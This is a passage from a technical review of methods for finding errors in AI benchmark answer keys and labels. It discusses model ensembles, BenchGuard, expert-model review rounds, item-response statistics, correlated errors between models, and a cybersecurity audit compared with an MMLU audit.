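| VitaminC (fact checking) | 160 | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 160 | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| Total | 640 | 182 | 84 | 46% |

Since there are only two labels, changing a wrong label always corrects it, and the break-even precision is 50%. Changing all 182 flagged labels would have corrected 84 and broken 98. But more than two thirds of the flags were right when the ensemble's confidence was above 95%, so changing only those labels would have improved the data. This confidence is a probability averaged across models and prompts, which may be more informative than a confidence rating in the text of a single model's answer.

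Nahum and colleagues did not measure recall. They assumed the stored label was right whenever the ensemble agreed with it, so their error rates, from 6.2% for PAWS to 21.2% for BEGIN, are minimums. They also report that models perform up to 15% better on the corrected labels. This figure may be too high because the experts re-examined only the items where the ensemble disagreed with the stored label.

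### High precision on marking faults

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* reports 98% precision for OpenAI's o1 on 100 GSM8K questions, the highest in any of these tests. The prompt told o1 to solve the question and compare its result with the key, then look for ambiguous wording, and finally check how the grader had marked several models' responses. o1 had to answer 0 or 1, name the type of fault, and justify the verdict in at most 15 words.

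One of the nine worked examples in the prompt was an ambiguous problem. Abraham owns 80 square metres of land and sells half of it for $50. He then sells "another 1/4 of his land" for $30 and the rest for $3 per square metre. If the quarter refers to the land he has left, he earns $170, which matches the answer key. If it refers to the original 80 square metres, he earns $140.

The reported precision of 98% doesn't quite fit a sample with about 30 invalid questions, where a single false flag would lower it to 97%. The 98% may be an average over several runs, or the share of all 100 verdicts that were correct. In the second case, o1 made two mistakes, and if both were false flags, its precision was about 94%. The paper doesn't report o1's recall or how many questions it flagged.

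Even a precision of 98% would be little evidence of how well o1 finds wrong keys, because about 28 of the 30 faults were in the marking. Mostly, o1 had to notice that a grader had rejected "10.00" where the key was 10, and the prompt described this kind of fault and gave two examples. The figure also doesn't apply to a benchmark with few errors, where the same rate of false alarms would make a larger share of the flags false.

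DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second after GSM8K was revised. Stanford AI Lab mentions this rise in connection with 88 flawed questions that Vendrow and colleagues had identified. Vendrow and colleagues counted only ambiguous questions and wrong keys as flaws, not faults in marking. The rise suggests that such flaws were worth repairing, but it isn't evidence that o1 finds them accurately either.

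### Cross-checking the files behind a task

A task in a benchmark for AI agents usually has an instruction, a reference program that produces the expected answer, a marking script and a software environment. Each may look reasonable alone but contradict another. BenchGuard, Tu and colleagues' auditing program, gives a model all four in one call and asks it to find inconsistencies and support them with evidence from the files. Wang and colleagues' auditor also works from a benchmark's own files.

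Tu and colleagues first ran BenchGuard on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed. The audit found 12 faults that the creators then confirmed. In one task, the instruction specifies a file of heart recordings called ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference program reads bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv. Another task requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the marking script checks for the drug name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails.

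Using only the benchmark's files, Claude Opus 4.6 found ten of the 12 faults, and the other four models found seven each. When the models could also see an agent's program and how the script had marked it, Opus found 11 and the others found between seven and ten. These shares do not measure recall, because the list contains only faults found during the audit and may omit faults that all the models missed.

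BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test because experts had corrected it independently of BenchGuard. They had reviewed 50 tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. Each of five models reported errors that exactly matched 8 to 13 of the issues. Together they found the 20 mentioned earlier (83.3%), or 23 counting partial matches. A language model matched the findings to the issues, but the researchers checked the exact matches by hand and found no mistakes. The audit by all five models cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes.

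This high combined recall came with many extra findings. The five models produced 383 findings, counting duplicates, of which 111 at least partly matched an expert's revision. The researchers judged 24 of the other 272 to be strong signs of a real inconsistency, and these came down to five problems after duplicates were removed. About 35% of the findings therefore either matched a revision or had strong support. The rest included minor requests for clarification and warnings that a different scientific choice would change the answer. Many of these may be true without justifying a change to the benchmark, so a meta-reviewer would need to judge whether a finding matters as well as whether it is accurate.

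The number of findings varied greatly between models. Gemini 3.0 Flash produced 114 findings for $0.53 and matched 11 of the issues exactly. Opus matched 13 with 66 findings, but cost $5.98. If a cheap meta-reviewer can reliably reject weak findings, Flash may be the better choice for the first pass.

The experts' revisions are an imperfect standard for judging these findings. One reference program drops two samples, KL3 and WL3, although the instruction doesn't mention excluding any samples. All five models flagged this, but the experts had not. In another task, the experts told agents to report a difference as a decimal instead of a percentage, even though the marker already accepted both. BenchGuard lost credit for not identifying that issue exactly. Tu and colleagues therefore call the share of matching findings agreement with the experts rather than precision.

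### Revising labels in rounds

Experts can be wrong about much more than formatting rules. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied claims from long research reports that AI systems had written after searching the literature. Specialists with PhD-level expertise proposed questions in their own fields, then labelled each claim in the resulting reports as supported, contradicted or inconclusive.

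To measure the specialists' accuracy, the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621 in the test set. They created 120 of these by planting errors in real sentences, such as a reversed cause and effect or a finding stated too broadly. The other 23 were narrow claims they had checked against the cited source. Working alone, the specialists labelled 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

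The labels then went through three rounds of challenges. In each round, a model checked the claims, and wherever it disagreed with the current label, it had to propose a new one with evidence. The specialist compared this evidence with the reasons for the existing label and accepted the change only if the model's case was stronger. The researchers call the procedure Audit-then-Score because they update the labels before using them to score the model. They used a stronger system in each round, and accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

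This resembles a two-stage review in which a model is the reviewer and a person is the meta-reviewer. Huang and colleagues report how often the specialists accepted good and bad challenges in the first round. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Before the challenge | Hidden claims | What the specialist did |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist wrong, model right | 40 | Corrected 32 |
| Specialist right, model wrong | 23 | Wrongly changed 4 |
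| Both wrong | 16 | Corrected none |
| Both right | 64 | Wrongly changed none |

The model was right in 40 (63%) of the 63 cases where only one of the two had the correct label. The specialists accepted 80% of its correct challenges and 17% of its mistaken ones, so 32 of their 36 changes (89%) were right. Human review in the second stage thus raised precision considerably, but it also rejected eight correct challenges. The 16 claims that both got wrong remained mislabeled.

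The specialists saw the same claims in every round, so some of the improvement could have come from looking again. The study had no comparison group that rechecked its work without a model. But in the first round, no specialist corrected a label unless the model had the right answer, which suggests that a second look alone was not enough.

If the researchers had treated the specialists' first labels as the truth, they would have counted all 40 of the model's correct objections as mistakes. Other tests can likewise understate a reviewer's precision if the people who made the reference labels missed the same errors as the people who wrote the key.

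Accuracy on the hidden claims is also a flawed measure because 84% of them contain planted errors. A checker that rejected every claim would score about 84%, well above the specialists' first result. Only 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. The rise to 90.9% is good evidence that the process finds planted errors, but 23 sound claims are too few to measure precisely how often it rejects a correct one.

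Huang and colleagues also replaced the specialists with models. Three systems labelled the claims separately and then judged one another's labels. In every pairing, this check produced more accurate labels than the reviewed system had given on its own. A weaker system judging a stronger one did about as well as the reverse. The researchers conclude that the result depends mostly on the evidence the two systems found between them. If that holds for answer keys, spending money on a better search may help more than spending it on a stronger judge.

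Requiring both a specialist and a model to approve each change made little difference. Accuracy rose from about 86% to 88% in the second round and fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third, a difference of one claim. The number of disagreements checked had a larger effect. In a simulation, final accuracy was 76.2% when specialists checked a quarter of the disagreements and 89.5% when they checked three quarters, almost as high as when they checked all of them.

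Each round required less work than the one before. The experts labelled all 621 claims at the start, then reviewed 361, 247 and 182 claims in the three rounds of challenges. Building the whole dataset took more than 400 hours of expert time. On the test set, the initial labelling took 65.5% of the experts' time and the last round took less than 6%.

### Statistics as a first stage

A statistical check can find suspicious items using only a record of which models matched the key. On a sound question, better models should match the key more often. If weak models match it and strong models don't, the key may be wrong.

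Land and Bikel turned this idea into a score with item response theory, a method that designers of school and psychological tests use to study their questions. It assumes that the probability of a model matching the key on an item is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor c is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing. The ceiling d is the probability that an extremely strong model matches the key, which should be close to 1 if the key is right.

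After estimating every model's ability, Land and Bikel fit two curves to each item, one with its ceiling fixed at 1 and one with its ceiling fixed at 0, which falls as ability increases. They flag an item if the falling curve fits the models' responses better, and rank flagged items by how much better it fits.

They applied the method to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. It flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or subjective (more than one answer was acceptable), compared with only 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 highest-ranked items, precision for wrong labels alone was 95%. The rates of 81% and 3% imply that the method found roughly 56% of the faulty items, so a reviewer that read only the flagged items would miss nearly half.

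However, GPT-5.4 rather than people labelled the items, after reading arguments from up to three models that agreed with the key and up to three that preferred the main alternative. Its labels could therefore favour the same answers as the strong models whose disagreement produced the flags. Removing GPT-5.4's own responses from the data left the ranking almost unchanged, but this doesn't rule out mistakes that many models share. Land and Bikel also reviewed the top flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 detected many real faults but sometimes defended the key on subjective items.

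*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* used human reviewers to test a similar method, which flags a question when models' success on it has an unusually low or negative correlation with their success on other questions. People reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) were invalid. On GSM8K, the review found 16 invalid questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed. No single statistic found all the known errors, and different statistics found different ones.

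Some of the human verdicts are debatable. One question from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, is whether cold-blooded animals are often fast, large, hairless or slow. The key is "hairless", and the human reviewers marked it wrong because they preferred "slow". But fish, frogs and snakes have no hair, so the key seems at least as good as the correction.

A statistical check can also mistake a hard question for a faulty one. Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and validated. Land and Bikel treated all the GPQA Diamond keys as correct because only specialists could judge them. On the six flagged questions, weak models appear to guess almost at random, while strong models choose the same plausible wrong option. An LLM reviewer might well choose that option too, and its agreement with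 the statistical check would then be no reason to change the key.

Errors can also go unnoticed in items on which all models agree. Land and Bikel had to remove 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, because such items can't distinguish weak models from strong ones. In most of them, every model matched the key, so an error shared by the key and all the models would be missed. In 27 others, every model rejected the key. Land and Bikel inspected these by hand, since they are obvious candidates for review.

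The method needs little new computation if many models' responses already exist, but it is less precise with fewer models. Of the top 100 items it flagged, 98% had wrong labels when it used all 114 models, 90% when it used 29, and 71% when it used seven. A much simpler method, which ranks items by how many of the ten best models gave answers that differed from the key, did nearly as well on the full data. Its precision in the top 200 was 91.5%, compared with 95% for the full method.

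A statistic can't show what is wrong with an item or what the new answer should be, and Land and Bikel recommend using their scores only to decide which items to review. An LLM reviewer could then read the highest-ranked items and look for evidence.

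## Experiments on whether the second model judges independently

A meta-reviewer is useful only if it rejects the reviewer's false flags, and it can't do that if it makes the same mistakes. Similar training may have given both models the same misconception. The meta-reviewer might also reach the right answer alone but adopt the reviewer's wrong answer after reading it. And if both calls run in one conversation, earlier exchanges can affect its decision. Most experiments on these effects use related tasks, such as answering questions a second time or finding planted errors, so their figures only roughly indicate how well a meta-reviewer would check answer keys.

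### Similar training and shared errors

When two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) covers more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, two models that both erred gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Models that shared a developer or an architecture had more correlated errors, as did larger and more accurate models, even when they shared neither.

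Some of this agreement may come from faulty keys. A leaderboard counts any answer that differs from the key as an error, so when the key is wrong, accurate models that give the same correct answer appear to share an error. Measuring shared errors properly requires reference answers that people have checked carefully.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used items that 100 people had each annotated. Nine models from seven families did natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of models, a correlation φ measures how far their errors fall on the same items. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391, and pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that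 k models are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports that its nine models provided only 2.18 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. About half of the mistakes on those items were wrong answers of "contradiction", though only 16.5% of the reference labels were contradictions, so the models seem to share a bias. People also disagree about some sentences of this kind, so a few of the 51 items may be debatable.

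The correlation can be turned into a rate of false confirmations. Suppose that two models working alone would each object to a share f of correct keys, and that these mistakes have correlation φ. When the first model objects to a correct key, the probability that the second does too is

f + φ(1 − f)

If f is 10%, this probability is 10% for independent models but about 45% at a correlation of 0.39. In the earlier example with 50 wrong keys, the review broke more keys than it repaired once the meta-reviewer confirmed more than about 36% of false flags. Avoiding this would require a correlation below about 0.29. The 0.39 figure may not apply to answer keys, since a model that can search and run code may make different mistakes from one that judges sentences from memory.

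*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much two reviews overlap when they come from the same model and when they come from different models. The test set has 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. The overlap in the table is the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number found by at least one of them.

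| Pair of reviews | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Claude in the session where it wrote the text, and Claude in a fresh session | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 twice | 59% |
| Claude twice, in fresh sessions | 52% |
| Claude in a fresh session, and GPT-5.4 | 46% |
| Claude in a fresh session, and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% |

Changing the model lowered the overlap, while changing only Claude's session did not. Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer errors than the other models, which may explain part of the difference.

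One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many as the mixed pair, and the difference could be due to chance. The gain may therefore come as much from GPT-5.4's ability as from its being a different model. The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, so independent reviews would have had about 24 errors in common, but these had 35.

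A model from another company also adds its own false alarms. Song used keywords to classify the 1,995 false alarms by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models, and attributed 187 of them to gaps in the reviewing model's knowledge. In 136 of those, the model reported that a real feature or tool did not exist. A meta-reviewer with a similar training cutoff could easily confirm such a flag, but a search of the tool's documentation would show that the feature or tool exists.

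### Reading the first answer

Two models with different knowledge can still make the same mistake if one reads the other's work. Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, tested this with 48 pairs drawn from 12 open-weight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first worked alone to answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge, programming and reasoning. Each model in a pair then read the other's full solution, with a warning that the solution might be wrong, and gave a final answer. Programs marked all the answers.

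One question asks how many natural numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. Only the squares of primes do, so the answer is the number of primes up to 31, which is 11. Llama-3.1-8B listed the primes up to 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 on its own. After reading Llama's solution, Qwen wrote down the correct limit of 31 but copied most of Llama's list, which stopped at 29, and answered 10.

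The second model often gave up a correct answer after reviewing the first model's solution. On questions that only the second model had answered correctly when working alone, its final answer was right 40% of the time if it was the stronger model of the pair, and 17% if it was the weaker. Most of the lost answers changed to the first model's wrong answer. Models that reviewed their own solutions kept more than 90% of these correct answers, so the second attempt itself did not cause the losses. The review significantly beat the stronger model's own answers in only 9 of the 96 combinations.

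Telling the second model to commit to its own answer before judging did not help. The model kept 55% of its correct answers with this prompt, compared with 61% with the ordinary prompt in the same tests. The other solution was already in the context, and in mathematics the model often judged without first committing to an answer. A meta-reviewer should therefore solve the question in a separate call that does not contain the proposal.

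Zhang and Shrestha also tried showing the second model its own answer beside the first model's. The second model returned to many of its correct answers, but to many of its wrong ones too. A small statistical program was more accurate at choosing between the two independent answers, using features such as their length and the models' token probabilities.

An outside judge model that had written neither answer did best. It read the question and both answers and estimated which was right. This raised accuracy by 4.1 points over the stronger model alone, while perfect choices would have raised it by 7.6. The result is encouraging for two-stage review because a meta-reviewer also chooses between two answers it did not write, the current key and the proposed one. But in most benchmarks the key is right much more often than an objection to it, so a judge that considers the two equally likely to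 be right will confirm too many flags.

The models in these pairs are small by current standards, and nearly all the tests had extended reasoning switched off. Two mathematics tests with reasoning on gave a similar result, and the review was about 3 points less accurate than the reviewing model alone. Frontier models may be harder to mislead, but the study did not test any in the reviewing role.

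A weak reviewer may do no checking at all. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* reports that the weakest reviewer in the olympiad experiment often restated a solution in polished language and declared it correct. In one case it approved a final answer of 6 when the reference answer was 133. These examples do not show how common the failure is.

A meta-reviewer may still recognize a real error more easily if it knows what kind of error the reviewer alleges. *Tampered ML* (2026) gives indirect evidence for this from a task in which models choose the sounder of two designs for a machine-learning study. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro corrected many of their mistakes when the prompt told them to look for a flaw, and more when it also named the type of flaw. But these prompts pointed to real flaws, so the results don't show how often a false hint would lead a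 model to report a flaw in a sound design. A meta-reviewer gets a false hint whenever the reviewer flags a correct answer.

### Good solvers and good reviewers

In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) give a reason not to pick the meta-reviewer with the highest benchmark score. They analysed 2,000 MMLU questions that four models had each answered alone, with a short justification. Each model had then reviewed the other three models' answers, which gave 8,000 answers and 24,000 reviews. Between 10% and 85% of 79 models had answered each question correctly, so disagreements are more common in this sample than in MMLU as a whole.

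The table shows two models reviewing answers by Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, to 1,000 of the questions. The number of correct drafts can be calculated from the other figures.

| | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when working alone | 803 | 803 |
| Correct drafts before the review | 786 | 786 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 98 | 93 |
| Correct drafts changed to wrong answers | 122 | 66 |
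| Correct answers after the review | 762 | 813 |

The two reviewers solved the questions equally well and corrected wrong drafts almost equally well, but they differed in how often they made correct drafts wrong. The answers after Haiku 4.5's review were worse than both the original drafts and the answers it gave on its own. Haiku 4.5 comes from the same company as the model whose work it reviewed, but similar training is not an obvious explanation for this result, because Haiku 4.5 changed too many answers.

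Across the four models' drafts, picking the reviewer with the best solo score gave 76.75% accuracy on new questions, while picking by the accuracy of the final answers gave 79.69%. For two of the four models, the second method meant keeping the drafts unreviewed. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reading a draft, because the solo answers came from a different prompt.

These reviewers were answering questions again, without instructions to leave a stored answer alone unless they could prove it wrong. That difference is important because reviewers who behaved this way on an answer key would break more correct keys than they repaired wrong ones. GPT-5.4-mini corrected 43% of the wrong drafts and spoiled 8% of the correct ones. At those rates, on 1,000 keys of which 50 are wrong, it would repair about 22 keys and break about 80. Haiku 4.5, at its own rates, would repair about 23 and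 break about 147.

The better test is to give each candidate a set of flags on which experts have already ruled. Bui and Mai show how to reduce the experts' work. A flag on which two candidates agree doesn't help to rank them, so experts only need to examine flags on which the candidates differ. On MMLU, Bui and Mai's method needed the correct answers to an average of 223 out of 700 questions to find a procedure within one percentage point of the best.

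But checking only disagreements can't reveal shared errors. Bui and Mai also examined 48 reports on the accuracy of electricity demand forecasts in Singapore. For each report, a model had calculated the average forecast error in a notebook and quoted a figure in the text. One procedure published the quoted figure, and the other published the latest notebook result. The procedures differed on five reports and were both wrong each time, so five checks were enough to prove that they were equally accurate across all 48 reports. The researchers then recomputed the other 43 figures from the source data and found that only eight were correct. The procedures had agreed on 35 wrong answers, in part because both relied on the same model's work.

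### Separate sessions

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 reviews its own work better in a fresh session. The experiment used the same 30 pieces and 150 planted errors as the comparison between models.

| Claude's review | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the finished piece | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request as well | 27.4% | 21.8% |
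| Session in which Claude wrote the piece | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Second review in that session | 21.0% | 22.7% |

During the second review in the writing session, Claude could see the first one. Of the four, this review is the most similar to a meta-reviewer that works inside the reviewer's conversation, although Claude was asked to search again, not to rule on the earlier findings. It had the lowest precision, and its score on a combined measure of precision and recall was significantly lower than the fresh session's.

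The fresh session's advantage over a single review in the writing session is much less certain. Song first reported it as significant based on one run, but it was no longer significant after Song averaged the runs and excluded one whose records might not be genuine model output. The precision figures are also too low, because a program counted any finding that didn't match a planted error as false, even if it was a real defect. The language of the reviews could have affected this matching too, since the program relied partly on Korean keywords and 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English.

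Earlier conversation about a different item can affect a model's judgment. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) asked three open-weight models to look for errors in solutions to mathematics problems. In one condition, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had checked another solution and then been asked to repair it. In the control condition, it contained an unrelated exchange of similar length. The new task was the same in both.

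The earlier audit and repair made all three models report fewer errors in correct solutions with each of five prompt wordings. The reduction ranged from 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points. For one model, the effect was clearly stronger when the earlier audit had reported an error, so the models were not just repeating a previous verdict of "correct".

False alarms can drop because a model has become better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, or because it has become more reluctant to object to anything. To distinguish these, Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested 929 solutions that contained errors. The models caught slightly fewer of them after the earlier audit. Statistically, the models had become more reluctant to object, and their ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones had not detectably improved. The reluctance was useful here because the models had been objecting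 far too often. In a manual check of 50 false alarms from one model, 41 of the objections were wrong.

Without the earlier audit, Qwen3.6-27B caught 90.8% of faulty solutions and objected to 18.5% of correct ones. With it, the model caught 90.5% and objected to about 15.7%. If 5% of the items were faulty, precision would rise from about 21% to 23%, which could mislead a maintainer who looks only at precision, since the model had become no better at recognizing errors. The order of the items would also matter, because a model that works through a long list in one conversation may treat the last item more leniently than the first.

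The effect did not appear in every model. The researchers excluded two Gemma models before the main analysis because their false-alarm rates did not change with the prompt, and one of them made slightly more false alarms after an earlier audit. With extended reasoning on, the two Qwen models made far fewer false alarms even without an earlier audit, and adding one lowered the rate by only a little over one percentage point. Starting a new call for every item avoids the problem with almost no downside.

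### Models from three companies on the same labels

Requiring several models to confirm an error should raise precision and lower recall. An audit of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, described in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues at Google, 2026), shows how much recall can fall. Each item in the dataset has two chatbot responses and a preference label recording which one a person considered better.

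Their first stage measured how the probability that a model gave to the stored label changed when the prompt also contained a similar labelled item, rather than asking a model to judge the label. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the 450 test items with the most unusual changes, each paired with the similar item that most reduced the label's probability. It confirmed 191 wrong labels among these items and their partners. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the same pairs.

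| Models that had to agree | Labels confirmed as wrong |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 191 |
| At least two of the three | 118 |
| All three | 38 |

Twenty of the 118 were not among Gemini's 191. At least one of the other two models therefore supported 98 of Gemini's verdicts, and neither supported the remaining 93.

No person checked the results, so the precision and recall of each rule are unknown. If all 191 labels were wrong, requiring all three models to agree would miss 80% of them. If only the 38 labels that all three models confirmed as errors were wrong, Gemini's precision would be 20%. Song and colleagues offer some evidence that stricter confirmation selects clearer errors. Three other models disagreed with the stored label on 73% to 83% of the items that Gemini had confirmed, and on 87% to 95% of those that all three judges had confirmed. But models with similar preferences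 would produce the same pattern even if the human labels were right.

Any two judges agreed on 60% to 68% of the pairs, which is not much better than chance. Gemini found a wrong label in 38% of the pairs, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%, so two judges would agree on 53% to 57% of pairs if their verdicts were unrelated. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to differences in how strict the models are about calling a label wrong. Low agreement here is therefore not a sign of a good panel, because a meta-reviewer also has to be accurate, and two judges can be independent just by making different random mistakes.

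Preference labels are also less clearly right or wrong than factual keys. Some are plainly wrong, such as one for an item in which a user who has been drinking asks about driving. The label favours a response that suggests trying to drive as a test over one that offers to call a taxi. But in many items both responses are acceptable or both are poor, and reasonable people would choose differently. A model's strictness matters much less for a question about the number of days in February 1900, so three models should agree on it more often.

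### Indirect evidence from peer review

Researchers have also compared AI judges on scientific papers and grant proposals. This evidence is indirect, because judging the quality of a paper or proposal is very different from checking whether an answer key is right.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in papers, gave models from three companies a record of those errors, and asked them whether a given review had detected each one. The models' verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, far above what the low agreement on preference labels would suggest. Much of that agreement presumably comes from all three being right, so it doesn't measure shared errors. But it shows that models from different companies can judge consistently when they have a definite record to compare against. A meta-reviewer is in a similar position if the reviewer has supplied a passage or calculation that settles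 the question.

Without such a record, agreement is harder to interpret. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) found that models' scores agreed more with one another than with those of human reviewers. This agreement may reflect real strengths in the proposals or a shared bias towards one kind of writing. *Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compares human and AI reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions and reports that the AI reviews agreed excessively both within and across papers. Having a language model rewrite a paper could also raise its AI scores significantly. Good writing might likewise make a mistaken flag more likely to be confirmed, which is another reason to withhold the reviewer's commentary from the meta-reviewer.

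### Choosing the second model and what it sees

The most useful test measures how often a candidate meta-reviewer confirms false flags from the reviewer it will work with. A maintainer can run the reviewer on items whose keys experts have checked, collect its false flags, and give them to each candidate along with some true ones. Suppose a candidate objects to 10% of ordinary correct keys when working alone but confirms 45% of the reviewer's false flags. The difference could come from shared misconceptions, the reviewer's evidence, or both. Running the candidate on the same questions without the evidence would help separate these causes.

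The test needs enough false flags to estimate the rate precisely. If a candidate confirms 36 out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 46%, which is too wide to show whether the second stage would do more good than harm in the earlier example.

A capable model from another company is a sensible first candidate, but its results matter more than which company made it. In Song's experiment, the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most distinctive findings but lower recall than Claude reviewing its own work. Zhang and Shrestha found that 22 of the 48 reviews by the weaker model of a pair made the stronger model's answers significantly worse. In seven of the nine combinations that beat the stronger model, the reviewer was weaker but within seven points of it. However, just as many reviews by slightly weaker models made the answers significantly worse.

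These experiments support having the meta-reviewer solve the question alone before it sees the proposal. It is less clear whether the meta-reviewer should then also be told the alleged type of error. A maintainer could test this by running both versions on the same flags and counting how many real errors and false flags each confirms.

When a script changes the answer key, precision matters most, so it makes sense to require several models to agree. But adding more votes does little to correct a misconception that all the models share. Running code or checking the original document is likely to help more with those errors than asking another model, provided that the code and the document don't come from the source of the original mistake.

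## Audits in which models or automated search confirm the errors

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, the cybersecurity audit from September 2026, used a search of authoritative sources as its second stage. Ten models first answered 48,662 questions from eight benchmarks. On 1,140 questions, at least half of the models that gave a readable answer agreed on an answer that differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of these questions using only approved sources, chiefly official vulnerability databases and internet standards, followed by software makers' security notices. Official sources took precedence in a conflict, and GPT-5.4 had to answer "uncertain" if the evidence was inconclusive.

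| GPT-5.4's ruling | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| The key is right | 653 | 65.4% |
| Both answers are wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

By these rulings, a script that replaced every flagged key with the models' majority answer would have corrected 238 keys and made 653 correct ones wrong. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models whose answers produced the flags, so it could have favored its own wrong answers. But it upheld the key in nearly two thirds of cases, so it did not just repeat the majority's answer.

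Two people then checked 50 of the rulings, drawn from all four kinds. They agreed with each other on 94% of the sample and, after settling their differences, confirmed 46 of the 50 rulings. GPT-5.4 was wrong on two, and the evidence it cited was not enough to decide the other two. The true share of sound rulings is therefore probably between 81% and 97%. Only some of the 50 were rulings that a key was wrong, the kind that would change a key, so the check is weaker evidence about the 238 confirmed errors than about GPT-5.4's rulings as a whole.

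The published examples vary in strength. In one clear-cut case, the question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The answer key gives 60 bytes, but the internet standard defines total length as header plus data, so the correct answer is 52 bytes.

Another question asks for a severity rating of a software flaw. The official database lists two ratings for the flaw. The key matches one, and most of the models gave the other. GPT-5.4 judged the key wrong because the flaw's description mentions only that an attacker could make the service unavailable. That reading is sensible, but the key is also an official rating, so the item might be better described as ambiguous than wrong.

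The weakest example is a question with several correct options, where the key is A and D but most models chose all four. GPT-5.4 quoted a security organisation's warning that data in a web address can end up in logs. The warning supports option A, which is already in the key, so it doesn't show that the key is missing an option. A meta-reviewer should be instructed to look for evidence against the stored answer, because evidence for part of the proposed answer may also be consistent with the stored one.

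AthenaBench and SecEval, two of the eight benchmarks, contain about a fifth of the questions but produced 89% of the flags. On SecEval, 927 questions have more than one correct option, and eight of the models each gave only one letter on 10% to 33% of them. If enough models give the same single letter, the filter flags the key even though it is correct. AthenaBench consists almost entirely of analytical tasks, such as rating a flaw from a short description, which models can easily misread in the same way.

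### Why unanimous models did better on MMLU

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder had far more success with a stricter filter, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remain unresolved.

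One question is about how importing an entertainment system made in China affects US net exports and GDP. The keyed answer is that both fall. All the models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports. The models' shared answer was correct on 61 of the 63 questions with wrong keys. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the correct option was neither the keyed answer nor the models' answer.

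MMLU-Redux's experts had already identified 34 of the 63 errors, so those have independent human support. The other 29 are less certain. EconoTimes says the researchers judged the errors themselves and also mentions experts, but it doesn't identify the experts or explain how anyone decided.

| | Cybersecurity audit | Yue and Vance |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 48,662 | 5,406 |
| Models | 10, including small specialised ones | 12, from three leading companies |
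| Agreement needed for a flag | At least half of the models | All of the models |
| Questions flagged | 1,140 (2.3%) | 69 (1.3%) |
| Wrong keys among the flags examined | 238 of 998 (24%) | 63 of 69 (91%) |

Most of the gap comes from false flags. Yue and Vance's filter flagged at most six correct keys, or about 1 in 900, while the cybersecurity filter flagged at least 653, or about 1 in 74. Confirmed errors were also more than twice as common per question on MMLU, which contributed to the gap, but the difference in false flags mattered about five times as much.

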